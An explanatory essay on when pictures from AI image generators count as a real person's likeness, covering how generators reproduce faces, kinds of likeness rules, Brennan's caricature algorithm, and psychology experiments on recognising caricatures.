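# Where likeness begins for image generators: caricature, recognition and parody

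## What "likeness" can mean when a machine draws a person

A likeness is a depiction by which viewers can tell which real person it shows. People have made likenesses since antiquity, and since the early 2020s anyone with an internet connection has been able to get one from an image generator, a program that makes a new picture from a request in ordinary words. The companies that build these programs, and the legislators and judges who deal with the results, have to decide when a picture counts as somebody's likeness. A picture of a film star that looks like a photograph is an easy case, a cartoon is harder, and a grossly exaggerated caricature is harder still.

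OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. No staff could look at each one, so any rule about likeness has to work when software applies it.

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random visual noise to a vast number of captioned pictures and adjust the program until it can predict, guided by each picture's caption, what noise to remove. Given a new request, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Other generators are autoregressive. They build the picture piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before. Companies do not always disclose which method they use. OpenAI declined to specify it for Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

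The pairing of pictures with words is the important part for likeness. According to *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024), a generator whose training pictures show many different people tends to blend them into average or indistinct faces, but with enough labelled pictures of one person, it can produce new images of that person in different settings and artistic styles. In principle, then, it can draw a cartoon of a politician whom no cartoonist has drawn.

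### How a real person gets into the picture

The simplest way to ask for a likeness is to type the person's name. Whether that works depends a good deal on fame. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, from film stars to obscure people, along with a made-up near miss for each, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. Four openly available generators made four pictures for every name, and face recognition software compared the pictures for the real names with a photograph of the person. The match tended to be closer for people whose Wikipedia pages were viewed more often, but the correlation was only moderate, from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the generator, where 1 would be perfect. For names that were rare or absent in the training data, the generators made up a plausible face from whatever the name suggested about sex or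 ethnicity. Among the least famous tenth, the results for real names could hardly be told apart from those for invented ones. These were older models, and newer commercial ones may have learned more faces, but typing a neighbour's name will probably still produce a stranger's face.

An image generator can draw someone who isn't famous if the user uploads a photograph. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a tool that puts people from a reference photograph into new settings and visual styles and keeps them "more recognizable" than before. In TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend*, a reporter followed a February 2026 trend of uploading a picture of yourself and asking the chatbot for a caricature of you and your job. The result included books, coffee and two dogs much like the reporter's own, which ChatGPT had taken from earlier conversations, so part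 of what tied the picture to the reporter had nothing to do with a face. Users of open models, whose files anyone can download, can also train a model on extra photographs of one person, after which a text label is enough to generate pictures of that person. Bariach and colleagues describe these techniques and the websites where people share the customised models.

An image generator can also produce a likeness of a real person when the user has supplied neither a name nor a photograph. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), mostly at Sony's AI research arm, tested fourteen generators in March 2026 for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. Some of their requests, written by a language model, described a famous subject without naming it, and about 27 to 28 per cent of these produced something recognisable. That figure overstates the rate for real people, because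 it averages celebrities with cartoon characters, superheroes, video game heroes and company logos, and celebrities had by far the lowest rate in the test as a whole. A few dozen words presumably identify a superhero's costume better than an actor's face. The software that judged the pictures was right about 68 per cent of the time on a separate set that people had checked, and it erred towards finding famous subjects that were not there.

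The same can happen by chance, even when the prompt doesn't describe a person. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open generator, sometimes produced the face of a real person who had modelled for an online shop when asked only for a piece of clothing. Such shops reuse one photograph of a model and change only the design on the shirt, so the training data repeatedly pairs the same face with the same few product words. The effect was weaker in the newer generators they tested. A user who gets such a picture has good reason to think the face is invented.

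A check on the text of a request can find a politician's name, but in the clothing case only the finished picture could reveal that a real person is in it.

### Four questions about one cartoon

Suppose a country's prime minister has a long chin, round red glasses and a silver bob, and nearly every adult there knows her face. A user asks an image generator for a cartoon of her as a ship's captain. Someone who asks whether the result is "her likeness" might mean any of four things.

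Likeness can mean resemblance or recognition. Resemblance is a comparison between a picture and a face, and it comes in degrees, since the chin may match where the eyes do not. Recognition depends on who is looking, so some viewers may recognise the person in a picture while others do not. Calling a person "identifiable" from a picture therefore requires specifying which viewers can match it to that one person.

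*Does the maker mean the picture to be her?* With a generator, the maker is most naturally the user, who chose whom to ask for. *Could a viewer take the picture for a photograph?* Nobody could if the captain has ink outlines and flat colours. Such a picture is stylised, meaning drawn, painted, cartooned or otherwise visibly not a photograph.

Small changes to the request, or to the audience, are enough to pull the answers apart.

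| The picture | Resembles her? | Viewers recognise her? | Maker means it to be her? | Could pass for a photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cartoon captain, seen in her own country | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same cartoon, seen where nobody knows her | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A cartoon teapot with a silver bob and round red glasses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A made-up mayor in a children's book who happens to come out with her face | Yes | Yes | No | No |
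| A cartoon that the user requested by her name, but with a stranger's face | No | No | Yes | No |
| A lifelike picture of a woman who does not exist | No | No | No | Yes |

Viewers see the prime minister in the teapot because they already know her public image. The hair and glasses are part of how she looks, but thousands of women could own those glasses, and a teapot has no face to compare with hers.

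The mayor's case raises an older problem, which philosophers call depiction. In 1968 Nelson Goodman argued that no amount of resemblance is enough to make one thing a representation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of his reasons: a copy of a painting resembles the original painting more closely than it resembles the sitter, yet it is a picture of the sitter. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so the prime minister's face resembles her portrait, but her face is not a picture of the portrait. Philosophers who think resemblance matters reply that it is only meant to explain what makes a portrait a *picture* of its subject rather than another kind of representation, such as a name. Something else, usually the artist's intention, makes the portrait represent that subject in the first place.

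On this view, the drawing of the mayor is not a picture of the prime minister, even if voters think it is. That may be the right account of what pictures are, but it is less useful to the prime minister, because voters see the same face whether or not the user intended the likeness, and a user who did intend it can always deny it.

The opposite mismatch has happened in public. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, examined pictures that circulated on social media as photographs of the US president kissing an aide. They could pass for photographs, but a comparison of the faces shows that the woman is plainly somebody else. Two online detectors rated the pictures as real, while a more reliable one found an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. The president was recognisable, but only the accompanying claim linked the aide to the pictures. A rule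 that depended on faces alone would therefore not protect her, even though the rumour was about her.

Definitions of likeness can combine several of these questions. Bariach and colleagues reviewed a series of legal disputes and concluded that what counts as a likeness depends on a consensus of viewers, not on any single objective trait. Their own definition requires that a depiction sufficiently identify a person and be likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. The second condition suits an advertisement with a celebrity look-alike, which relies on that doubt, but it suits cartoons badly. Nobody in the prime minister's country is uncertain whom the ship's captain represents, so on a strict reading, the more successfully a cartoon identifies its subject, the more clearly it fails the second condition. Bariach and colleagues also point out that a deepfake (an AI-made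 picture or video of a real person) often aims to pass as real, whereas a likeness can appear in any kind of generated image. That fits better with the simpler definition, which requires only that viewers can tell whom a picture shows.

### Four kinds of rule

Whether a picture identifies someone is a separate question from whether it should be forbidden. Newspapers regularly print editorial cartoons of recognizable people, and such a cartoon fails if nobody can tell who it shows.

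Rules about pictures of real people come in four basic kinds. A recognisability rule applies whenever viewers can tell who is in the picture. A realism rule applies only when a viewer could mistake the picture for a real record. A consent rule depends on whether the person agreed or opted out. A harm rule depends on how the picture affects the person or others.

The picture alone shows that the cartoon captain falls under a recognisability rule but not a realism rule. Applying the other two kinds of rule requires information from outside the picture. The picture doesn't show whether the prime minister agreed to it. The harm depends on what the captain is doing and where the picture circulates. Showing her steering the ship onto the rocks is ordinary political mockery, but drawing her naked on the deck is not, however roughly she is drawn.

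Actual policies mix these kinds of likeness. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's risks and safeguards, names "heightened realism" as a new source of risk because it could make deepfakes more convincing. It also lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things the safeguards should prevent. An ink drawing can be compromising even though it raises no worry about realism.

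### Why caricature is a puzzle

A picture can become less realistic without making the person in it harder to recognise. Many people instead imagine a single scale from photograph to painting, cartoon and stick figure, with the person less identifiable at each step. If that were right, a company's task would be fairly easy, because it could choose a point on the scale and stop worrying about identification beyond it. Rules based on recognisability and rules based on realism would then differ only in where they drew the line.

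Caricature seems to refute this. A caricature exaggerates how a face differs from an average one. If an artist draws the prime minister with an enormous chin, the drawing looks very different from any photograph of her, yet voters still recognize her at once. They may even recognize her faster than they would from an accurate drawing. Psychologists have tested this possibility in experiments.

Part of the trouble is that a picture can be "far from a photograph" in two ways that need not go together. Its surface can differ, with ink and flat colour in place of skin and light. Its proportions can also differ. A careful pencil portrait has a drawn surface but accurate proportions. An image generator can produce the reverse, a face with the texture of a photograph, down to the pores and hairs, but a hugely exaggerated chin. Nobody would take that for an accurate record of the person's face, though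 the person may still be unmistakable.

If neither departure reliably stops a picture from showing a particular person, a company cannot justify allowing cartoons by claiming that they show nobody in particular. It would need another reason, such as that cartoons deceive no one or that people should be free to mock those who govern them.

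## How a caricature is made: exaggerating the difference from an average face

To test the effect of exaggerating a face, an experimenter needs drawings that differ from an accurate one only by a known amount of exaggeration. Cartoonists can't reliably supply them, because someone who lengthens a chin by hand will also thicken a line or drop a wrinkle. Susan Brennan's *Caricature Generator* (1982), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solved this problem with a computer program, and many later studies of face perception used her method.

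Brennan turned an old idea into a calculation. Francis Grose, whom Brennan quotes, wrote in 1791 that a slight deviation from the usual proportions gives a face its character, and that the same deviation, "aggravated", makes a caricature. Mo, Lewis and Neumann call this rule "Exaggerating the Difference from the Mean" in *Improved Automatic Caricature by Feature Normalization and Exaggeration*, and describe it as widely accepted among caricaturists.

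### The caricature generator, step by step

Brennan's first version represented a face with 135 points. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) describes the version psychologists took up, which used 169 points joined into 37 lines.

The operator marks the points by eye on a photograph taken from the front, always in the same order. Some points are at definite places, such as the tip of the nose, and others are spaced along a contour. The program draws smooth curves through them. Every face gets the same lines, so any point on one face has a counterpart on every other. If hair hides an ear, the operator estimates its position and the program stores it as an invisible line.

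The program then needs a norm face, an average face to compare this one with. Rhodes and colleagues made separate norms for men and women by averaging the positions of the points across several faces. They tried averaging the three faces of each sex that students had rated most typical, and averaging all the faces of that sex in the set, and found no clear advantage for either method. The program scales and shifts the two faces until their pupils coincide, so that a person who sat closer to the camera doesn't appear to have a larger face.

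Finally, the program measures how far, and in which direction, each point on the face lies from its counterpart on the norm. It moves every point along that line by the same fraction of the distance:

**new point = face point + k × (face point − norm point)**

The number k is the exaggeration level. At k = 0 the drawing is veridical, meaning accurate in its proportions. A positive k gives a caricature, and a negative k gives an anticaricature, which shrinks the person's differences from the norm. At k = −1 the drawing is the norm face.

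The prime minister with the long chin is an example. All the measurements below are invented and are in millimetres, with the faces aligned on the pupils.

| Measurement | Norm | Her face (k = 0) | k = −0.5 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin tip, below the pupils | 115 | 130 | 122.5 | 137.5 | 145 |
| Nose tip, below the pupils | 48 | 44 | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| Jaw corner, out from the midline | 62 | 58 | 60 | 56 | 54 |
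| Jaw corner, below the pupils | 76 | 80 | 78 | 82 | 84 |
| Eyebrow, above the pupils | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

When the program exaggerates a woman's differences from the average face, her chin moves most because it was furthest from average. Her slightly short nose gets shorter, and her eyebrow, which is exactly average, doesn't move. No one has to mark the chin as distinctive beforehand.

The choice of norm changes the caricature. Brennan caricatured one man against a face with Leonardo da Vinci's ideal proportions and then against a composite of ten white men from Aspen, Colorado. Both versions exaggerated his long face and wide mouth, but the lines moved by noticeably different amounts. The method also has no built-in limit on exaggeration, so at high levels an eye can rise above its eyebrow. Brennan found that one early version reached "facelessness" at a k of about 1 to 1.5.

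The first caricatures of this kind were line drawings, but the arithmetic works on any picture whose points someone can mark. In *Synthesising continuous-tone caricatures*, Benson and Perrett applied it to photographic-quality colour images of faces, using 186 points.

The method is especially useful for research because the drawings at k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 are equally far from the accurate one. When Rhodes and colleagues showed 25 per cent distortions to students who didn't know the people drawn, the students judged the caricature and the anticaricature about equally similar to the accurate drawing. But people who knew the faces named 50 per cent caricatures about four times as fast as the matching anticaricatures. Since the amount of distortion was the same, its direction must matter.

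### Faces as positions in a space

Most explanations start from face space. Brennan's program describes a face by 169 points with two coordinates each, so each face is one position in a space of 338 dimensions. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reviews the psychological version, which Valentine proposed in 1991. On this theory, people store each face as a position on many dimensions, with similar faces close together. Nobody has established what the dimensions are. They might include head height, the distance between the eyes, or something as general as age. Lewis estimated from a computer model of caricature data that people use between 15 and 22 dimensions.

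Faces are clustered most densely around the average and thin out further away. A distinctive face therefore has few near neighbours, while a typical one has many that a viewer could mistake for it. A caricature moves a face straight away from the average, and an anticaricature moves it straight towards the average. There are three main accounts of why moving a face away from the average might make it easier to recognise.

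One explanation for why a caricature can seem a better likeness than an accurate drawing is that memory exaggerates. If people remember the prime minister's chin as longer than it is, a mildly exaggerated drawing will match their memory better than an accurate one. Rhodes and colleagues leaned towards this explanation in 1987, because students who had only just seen photographs of strangers did not rate the caricatures as the best likenesses. The preference seemed to need a long-term memory of the face. But the effect can occur without exaggerated memories. Tanaka, in *Caricature Recognition in a Neural Network*, trained a very small network on unexaggerated faces, and it still responded more strongly to caricatures.

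Another account is norm-based coding, in which people store how each face differs from an average one. The direction of the difference identifies the person, and the distance from the average indicates how unusual the face is. A caricature keeps the direction and increases the distance, so it presents the same identity more strongly.

In the remaining account, absolute coding, people store the positions of faces without reference to a norm, and a caricature helps because fewer other faces lie near it. Suppose a viewer knows the prime minister and a newsreader, whose faces differ only in the distance from pupils to chin, which is 130 mm for the prime minister and 124 mm for the newsreader. An anticaricature of the prime minister at 122.5 mm is 7.5 mm from her real measurement but only 1.5 mm from the newsreader's, so the viewer names the wrong woman. A caricature at 137.5 mm is also 7.5 mm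 from the prime minister's measurement, but it is 13.5 mm from the newsreader's.

That explains why caricatures beat anticaricatures. A caricature could also beat an accurate drawing, which matches the stored face exactly, if recognition depends on how much better the drawing matches the right face than other faces. In Lewis's model, similarity falls off along a bell curve as two faces move apart. With a standard deviation of 6 mm, the accurate drawing would score 1 for the prime minister and 0.61 for the newsreader, while the caricature would score 0.46 and 0.08. The caricature matches the prime minister less closely, but the ratio between its two scores is nearly six to one, compared with less than two to one for the accurate drawing.

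### Testing the accounts with sideways distortions

Norm-based and absolute coding both predict that caricatures will be recognised better than anticaricatures, so that comparison can't decide between them. Rhodes, Carey and colleagues (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, added a distortion that moves each point as far as a caricature would, but at right angles to the line between the face and the norm. The prime minister's jaw corner, for instance, is 4 mm further in and 4 mm lower than the norm's. A 50 per cent caricature moves it another 2 mm in and 2 mm down. The added distortion moves it 2 mm in and 2 mm up, or 2 mm out and 2 mm down.

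If viewers rely on the direction in which a face differs from the norm, sideways distortions should be especially hard to recognise, because they change that direction. If viewers rely only on a face's position and how crowded the faces around it are, sideways drawings should fall between caricatures and anticaricatures in how well people recognise them, because they lie in a region of middling density. Carey earlier found that people recognised sideways distortions even less well than anticaricatures, which only norm-based coding could explain. But a scaling mistake had made those sideways drawings more distorted than intended.

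In the first of the 1998 experiments, 24 students tried to name line drawings of 28 famous people, with a list of the names in front of them. In the second, 48 students learned names for 28 strangers, shown in photographs, and for 28 irregular four-sided shapes, which the experimenters distorted using a square as the norm. The table gives the percentage of drawings students named correctly at 50 per cent distortion.

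| Drawing | Famous faces | Newly learned faces | Four-sided shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 56 | 52 | 62 |
| Accurate | 54 | 53 | 69 |
| Sideways distortion | 47 | 47 | 59 |
| Anticaricature | 33 | 38 | 42 |

Carey's earlier result did not recur. Sideways drawings did better than anticaricatures every time, as absolute coding predicts. The accurate shapes had an unfair advantage because the students had learned from those same drawings. The similar pattern for shapes suggests that the effect is not limited to faces.

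The ranking alone doesn't refute norm-based coding, because sideways drawings are also more distinctive than anticaricatures, and that might outweigh the damage from changing direction. Rhodes and colleagues therefore had students rate how easily they could pick each face out of a crowd, then calculated what predicted correct naming with other factors held constant. For famous faces, distinctiveness was by far the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.72. Moving a drawing off the line between the face and the norm did no extra harm. Distance from the norm gave no extra help, and people named famous faces slightly faster when the drawing was nearer to average, other things being equal. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that absolute coding had the stronger support and that caricatures work mainly because they are distinctive.

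I would put less weight on the 0.72 than on the rest.

The raters answered a question close to "how recognisable is this face?", and in the first experiment they were the same students who had just tried to name the faces. With separate raters in the second experiment, the correlation for faces fell to 0.27, and the amount of distortion mattered about as much. Distinctiveness and distance from the norm are also correlated, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

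Later work has revived norm-based coding, some of it using adaptation, in which staring at one thing alters how the next thing looks. Valentine and colleagues describe an experiment in which people stared at an "anti-face", a face on the opposite side of the average from a particular person's. Afterwards they could identify that person from a weaker version of the face. The effect is considerably smaller when the line between the two faces does not pass near the average. Computer models without a norm can also reproduce such after-effects, and Valentine and colleagues regard the role of the norm as an open question. Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023), in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, are more confident about its role. They cite recordings from macaques in which neurons fire faster the further a face lies from the average in their preferred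 direction. In their own brain scans of nine volunteers, however, the average response to increasingly exaggerated faces rose in regions that respond to objects, but not consistently in those that respond to faces.

The three accounts agree on the main point about likeness. Moving a face away from the average can leave it recognisable, while moving it the same distance towards the average, which produces an anticaricature, removes what sets it apart. If a company tried to prevent likenesses by requiring a minimum geometric distance from a person's photograph, its rule would treat a caricature and an anticaricature alike, although the anticaricature conceals the person far better.

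### What artists and image generators add

Brennan's program applies the same rule to every point, except that her first version exaggerated the hairline less because it depends on how the hair happens to fall. Human caricaturists choose which features to emphasise. Brennan quotes a drawing manual's advice to play up the unusual aspects of a face and minimise or omit the rest. Artists also combine viewpoints, for example by putting a nose seen from the side on a face seen from the front.

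Caricaturists add things that are not part of the face. When Gerald Ford became US president, cartoonists struggled to find a feature worth exaggerating, and Brennan recounts that they used the symbols of his office and his supposed clumsiness instead. David Levine drew the writer Samuel Beckett as a buzzard. In nineteenth-century France, the authorities prosecuted Charles Philipon for depicting King Louis-Philippe as a pear. He responded with a series of drawings in which the king's head turns into the fruit by stages, and argued in his defence that no single step was enough to incriminate him.

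AI-made caricatures also mix these ingredients. *Technology Networks' AI Program Learns to Draw Caricatures* describes CariGANs, a system in which one component exaggerates the shape of a face and another changes its look, including pencil strokes and shadows. General image generators don't separate the two as cleanly. A user who types "caricature" sets no value of k, and the program may change the chin, skin, clothes and background at once and add props, as ChatGPT did for TechRadar's reporter.

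Brennan's 169 points don't capture the prime minister's red glasses or the silver colour of her hair. Voters who recognise a generated caricature of her may rely on those features as much as on her chin, and experiments that vary only k can't separate their effects.

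## Are caricatures recognised better than accurate pictures?

Since the 1980s psychologists have used Brennan's program and its successors to test whether people recognise someone more easily from a caricature than from an accurate picture. A caricature could have an advantage if more viewers give the right name, if they give it faster, if they judge it to look more like the person, or if learning a stranger's face from it helps them recognise the person later. An advantage on one of these measures often does not appear on the others.

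The result also depends on the comparison picture. Some researchers compare a caricature with an accurate drawing in the same line style, and others compare it with a photograph. People can recognise a caricature better than the drawing but worse than the photograph.

### Naming colleagues from 37 lines

In their 1987 experiments, Rhodes and colleagues used the program to make three drawings of each of 18 members of Stanford University's psychology department: an accurate drawing, a 50 per cent caricature and a 50 per cent anticaricature. Twenty graduate students who knew these people then tried to name them. Each student saw each face only once, with six faces in each version, so nobody could use one drawing of a person as a clue to another. The students were timed, and they could look at each drawing for up to a minute and guess more than once.

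The students named 38 per cent of the accurate drawings, 33 per cent of the caricatures and 27 per cent of the anticaricatures. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. With 20 students and six drawings of each kind, the gap between accurate drawings and caricatures is about six correct answers out of 120.

The times differed far more. When students got the name right, they took an average of 3.2 seconds for a caricature, 6.4 seconds for an accurate drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature. Rhodes and colleagues thought an anticaricature might force students to mentally run through everyone in the department, while a caricature brought the name to mind without that search.

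The students recognised caricatures about twice as fast as accurate drawings. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on few answers. Because the students named only about a third of the drawings, each contributed roughly two response times per version, and the researchers filled any gaps with averages. Times also varied much more for accurate drawings, with a standard deviation of 6.0 seconds against 1.7 for caricatures. A few students who took a long time over an accurate drawing may account for much of the difference.

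One student, an amateur artist who often drew faces, named every caricature, 83 per cent of the accurate drawings and half of the anticaricatures. The others probably did badly because the drawings had no shading or hair colour, and the same 37 lines in every face made everyone look somewhat alike. Rhodes and colleagues compared their figures with a 1978 experiment by Davies, Ellis and Shepherd, in which people recognised 90 per cent of photographs of famous people, 47 per cent of detailed line drawings and 23 per cent of outlines. Brennan's drawings have about as much detail as the outlines, so experiments that compare caricatures with accurate drawings in this style are comparing two kinds of poor picture.

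### What changes when viewers know who is meant

A few minutes after failing to name most of the drawings, the same students learned who was in each one and rated how good a likeness it was. Once they knew, they almost always saw the resemblance, and they rated the accurate drawings and the mild caricatures as moderately good likenesses.

Rhodes and colleagues mention the effect of hearing the name to explain why the ratings were higher than the naming scores would suggest. They add that the students had by then got used to the style of drawing. The experiment was not designed to measure the effect, and nobody rated the same drawing before and after hearing the name, so its size is unknown. But the students failed to name two drawings in three and then saw the resemblance in nearly all of them. That is a large change, and practice with the style seems unlikely to explain all of it.

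Someone who asks an image generator for the prime minister as a ship's captain already knows who the captain is meant to be, and so does an employee who checks the picture against the request. Both will probably see her in it, even if a voter who came across it without a caption would see only a woman in a peaked cap. To learn whether the picture identifies her, a company would have to show it to people who had not read the request.

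A list of candidates gives viewers a weaker form of the same help. In their 1998 experiment with famous faces, Rhodes and colleagues gave viewers separate lists for men and women, so a viewer only had to decide which of 14 names fitted a face. That is much easier than identifying someone from among everyone the viewer has ever seen. It may partly explain why viewers named more than half of the accurate drawings, against 38 per cent in 1987, though the faces also differed. The 1998 score is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a passer-by would recognise such a drawing.

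### Speed and accuracy in later drawing experiments

A 1998 study did not replicate the speed advantage for caricatures. Viewers took an average of 3.0 seconds to name an accurate drawing of a famous face and 3.3 seconds to name a caricature, a difference that could be due to chance. They were slower with anticaricatures, at 4.1 seconds.

Each viewer saw seven versions of every face, so seeing an easy version might have helped them name a harder one. Rhodes and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first version each viewer saw. Naming scores all fell, to 50 per cent for caricatures, 44 per cent for accurate drawings and 22 per cent for anticaricatures, but their order stayed the same.

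The exaggeration also has to be large enough to affect recognition. When Rhodes and colleagues tested newly learned faces at 25 per cent, viewers did no better with caricatures than with anticaricatures. The usual advantage for caricatures appeared only at 50 per cent.

Other experiments have found that people recognise caricatures better than accurate pictures. Mauro and Kubovy reported in 1992 that people recognised caricatures better than the faces they were based on. Benson and Perrett, who had earlier adapted Brennan's method to warp photographs, returned to line drawings of famous people in *Visual processing of facial distinctiveness* (1994). They concluded that caricatured drawings gave viewers better access to their memories of those faces. The viewers could also judge correctly whether a drawing was accurate, even when they saw only the features inside the face. So a caricature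 can help people remember who someone is better than an accurate drawing does, even when they know its proportions are wrong.

*Facial distinctiveness and the power of caricatures* gives evidence that these results do not depend on long acquaintance with a famous face. In three experiments, people learned strangers' names from photographs, then tried to name them from line drawings in two of the experiments and from photographic images in the third. Each time, they recognised caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted pictures, and better than anticaricatures. Unusual faces were easier to name overall, but caricature did not help more with them than with ordinary ones, even though an unusual face offers more to exaggerate.

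### Caricatures against photographs

In two early experiments, Hagen and Perkins (1983) and Tversky and Baratz (1985) compared caricatures directly with photographs. Both pairs showed people faces and later tested whether they could tell the ones they had seen from new ones. Neither pair found that caricatures gave people any advantage. Tversky and Baratz also asked people to match faces with names, and again found no advantage for caricatures.

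Rhodes and colleagues objected to both. A photograph has so much more information than a hand-drawn caricature that it could be recognised better even if exaggeration helps. Hagen and Perkins had also used strangers, whom viewers saw for three to five seconds, which may be too short to form a lasting memory of what makes a face distinctive. The objections are fair if the aim is to learn how people store faces, because the experimenter then needs two pictures that differ only in exaggeration. They carry less weight if the question is whether a newspaper cartoon identifies a politician as well as a press photograph does, because readers see the two pictures with all their differences.

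For a cleaner test, Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures*, exaggerated photographs of seven famous faces by 16, 32 and 48 per cent. The change of medium matters because a colour photograph already gives viewers skin, shading and hair to go on. Police artists and psychologists who work on witness pictures have since concluded from such experiments that exaggeration does not improve recognition of clear photographs of people whom viewers know well, since viewers recognise them nearly perfectly anyway. *Understanding the multi-frame caricature advantage for recognising facial composites*, by Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, summarises the literature in this way.

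The most detailed figures come from Itz, Schweinberger and Kaufmann (2016), in *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions*. They took colour photographs of 96 famous people and 96 strangers and exaggerated the shape of the face, its colouring or both, by 15, 30 or 45 per cent. Thirty-one young adults saw each photograph for up to a second and a half and pressed a key to say whether they knew the face. For famous people, exaggerating the shape made no reliable difference. Viewers called 91.5 per cent of the accurate photographs familiar, in an average of 656 milliseconds, and 90.1 per cent of those exaggerated by 45 per cent, in an average of 651 milliseconds.

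Scores for famous faces left some room for improvement, so the lack of a gain wasn't simply because people recognised every face. The lack of a loss is equally striking, since exaggerating every feature's difference from the average face by almost half hardly affects whether fans recognise a film star.

Itz and colleagues found a benefit for strangers when they exaggerated shape alone. The correct answer for a stranger was "unfamiliar", and viewers gave it 97.7 per cent of the time for accurate photographs and 98.3 per cent at 45 per cent exaggeration, with a dip to 96.4 per cent at the mildest level. The gain is less than one percentage point and does not grow steadily with exaggeration, so it has little practical importance. It also concerns only judging that a face is unfamiliar, since viewers in this experiment did not have to identify anyone.

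The table shows results from the two drawing experiments and the photographic one. The caricature results are for the strongest exaggeration used in each naming or familiarity test of known people.

| Experiment | Pictures | Correct, accurate picture | Correct, caricature | Time, accurate picture | Time, caricature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and colleagues, 1987 | Line drawings of colleagues, 50% exaggeration | 38% | 33% | 6.4 s | 3.2 s |
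| Rhodes and colleagues, 1998 | Line drawings of famous people, list of names in view, 50% exaggeration | 54% | 56% | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Itz and colleagues, 2016 | Colour photographs of famous people ("familiar or not?"), 45% exaggeration of shape | 91.5% | 90.1% | 0.66 s | 0.65 s |

Only the two 1987 times in the table differ by a statistically reliable amount. Absolute values should not be compared across rows, because saying that a face is familiar is much easier than naming it.

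### When the picture is hard to see

Exaggeration helps recognition most when a picture gives viewers little information. Lee and Perrett, whose work Itz and colleagues review, found that exaggerating the shape of famous faces in photographs improved recognition only when the picture appeared for 33 milliseconds. Exaggerating the colouring improved recognition at 67 and 100 milliseconds. They argued that caricature makes up for information lost through a short viewing time or the lack of colour in a line drawing. Lee, Byatt and Rhodes (2000), in *Caricature effects, distinctiveness, and identification*, also found that caricature improved recognition of briefly shown photographs.

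That account explains much of the disagreement between the drawing and photograph experiments, because a 37-line drawing is a degraded picture of a face even if the viewer can look at it for a minute.

In *Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations*, McKone, Robbins and colleagues (2018) showed 40 students with normal sight photographs altered to imitate poor eyesight. The photographs were either blurred or turned into patterns of fuzzy dots, which imitate what people see with a bionic eye. The students rated two people as looking more different from each other when both faces had 60 per cent caricature. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, caricature raised accuracy in recognising blurred faces by 6 to 14 per cent when the task was moderately difficult.

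McKone and colleagues also tested cruder caricatures. They usually place 147 points on a face by hand, but for these they used software that automatically placed only 68, with none on the forehead or ears. The cruder caricatures gave about half the benefit, so an exaggeration can help people tell faces apart without tracing every contour.

Caricature has also helped some patients see differences between faces. In *Improving face identity perception in age-related macular degeneration via caricaturing*, Lane, Rohan and colleagues (2018) tested 12 people aged 66 to 93 with this disease, which destroys central vision. They tested each of the 19 affected eyes separately, using pairs of faces exaggerated by 0, 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Stronger caricature made the two people look more different in 14 eyes, including all nine with mild vision loss and five of the ten with moderate or severe loss.

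The patients always knew they were looking at two different people and never had to name anyone. A caricature could make the prime minister look less like a newsreader but also less like herself, and a difference rating would measure only the first change. McKone's laboratory responds that its difference ratings have agreed well with its memory tests.

Composites, the pictures of offenders that witnesses build with a police artist or a computer program, are a third kind of poor picture. The police hope that someone who knows the offender will recognise the composite. In a 2007 experiment that Frowd and colleagues describe, viewers named 28.8 per cent of ordinary composites, and 42.4 per cent when they could also see the composite at 20 other levels, from a 30 per cent anticaricature to a 30 per cent caricature. A fixed level of caricature did not raise naming overall, because the level that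 suited a given composite varied considerably from viewer to viewer.

Frowd and colleagues ran four further experiments to find out which part of the range caused the improvement. In one, 56 people saw composites of male celebrities either as still pictures or as looping animations of the whole range, the caricature half or the anticaricature half. Viewers did best with the whole range, but most of the improvement came from the caricature half. In another, viewers did no worse when the versions were in a jumbled order, so the improvement did not depend on watching the face change in one direction.

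Frowd and colleagues inferred that witnesses usually build composites that are too close to the average face. If they are right, exaggerating a composite corrects part of the witness's error. Because the composite is inaccurate to begin with, the results don't show that a caricature is recognised better than an accurate picture. An image generator that has learned somebody's face only weakly may make a similar mistake, since generators tend to blend people into average faces. If so, asking for a caricature might produce a more recognisable picture than asking for a portrait, though none of these experiments tested generated pictures.

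Viewers who tried to name the composites in the animation experiment gave a wrong name about a third of the time. Caricature did not change this rate, which suggests that the extra correct names did not come from more guessing. A poor picture of one person can also lead viewers to name someone else.

### Which picture looks most like the person

The results differ again when experimenters ask which picture is the best likeness. After the naming test, the Stanford students of 1987 ranked seven drawings of each colleague by likeness, ranging from a 75 per cent anticaricature to a 75 per cent caricature in steps of 25 percentage points. The drawings they ranked first were exaggerated by about 16 per cent on average. None of the drawings had that level of exaggeration, but the average would be about 16 if, for example, the students had picked the 25 per cent caricature about two times in three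 and the accurate drawing the rest of the time.

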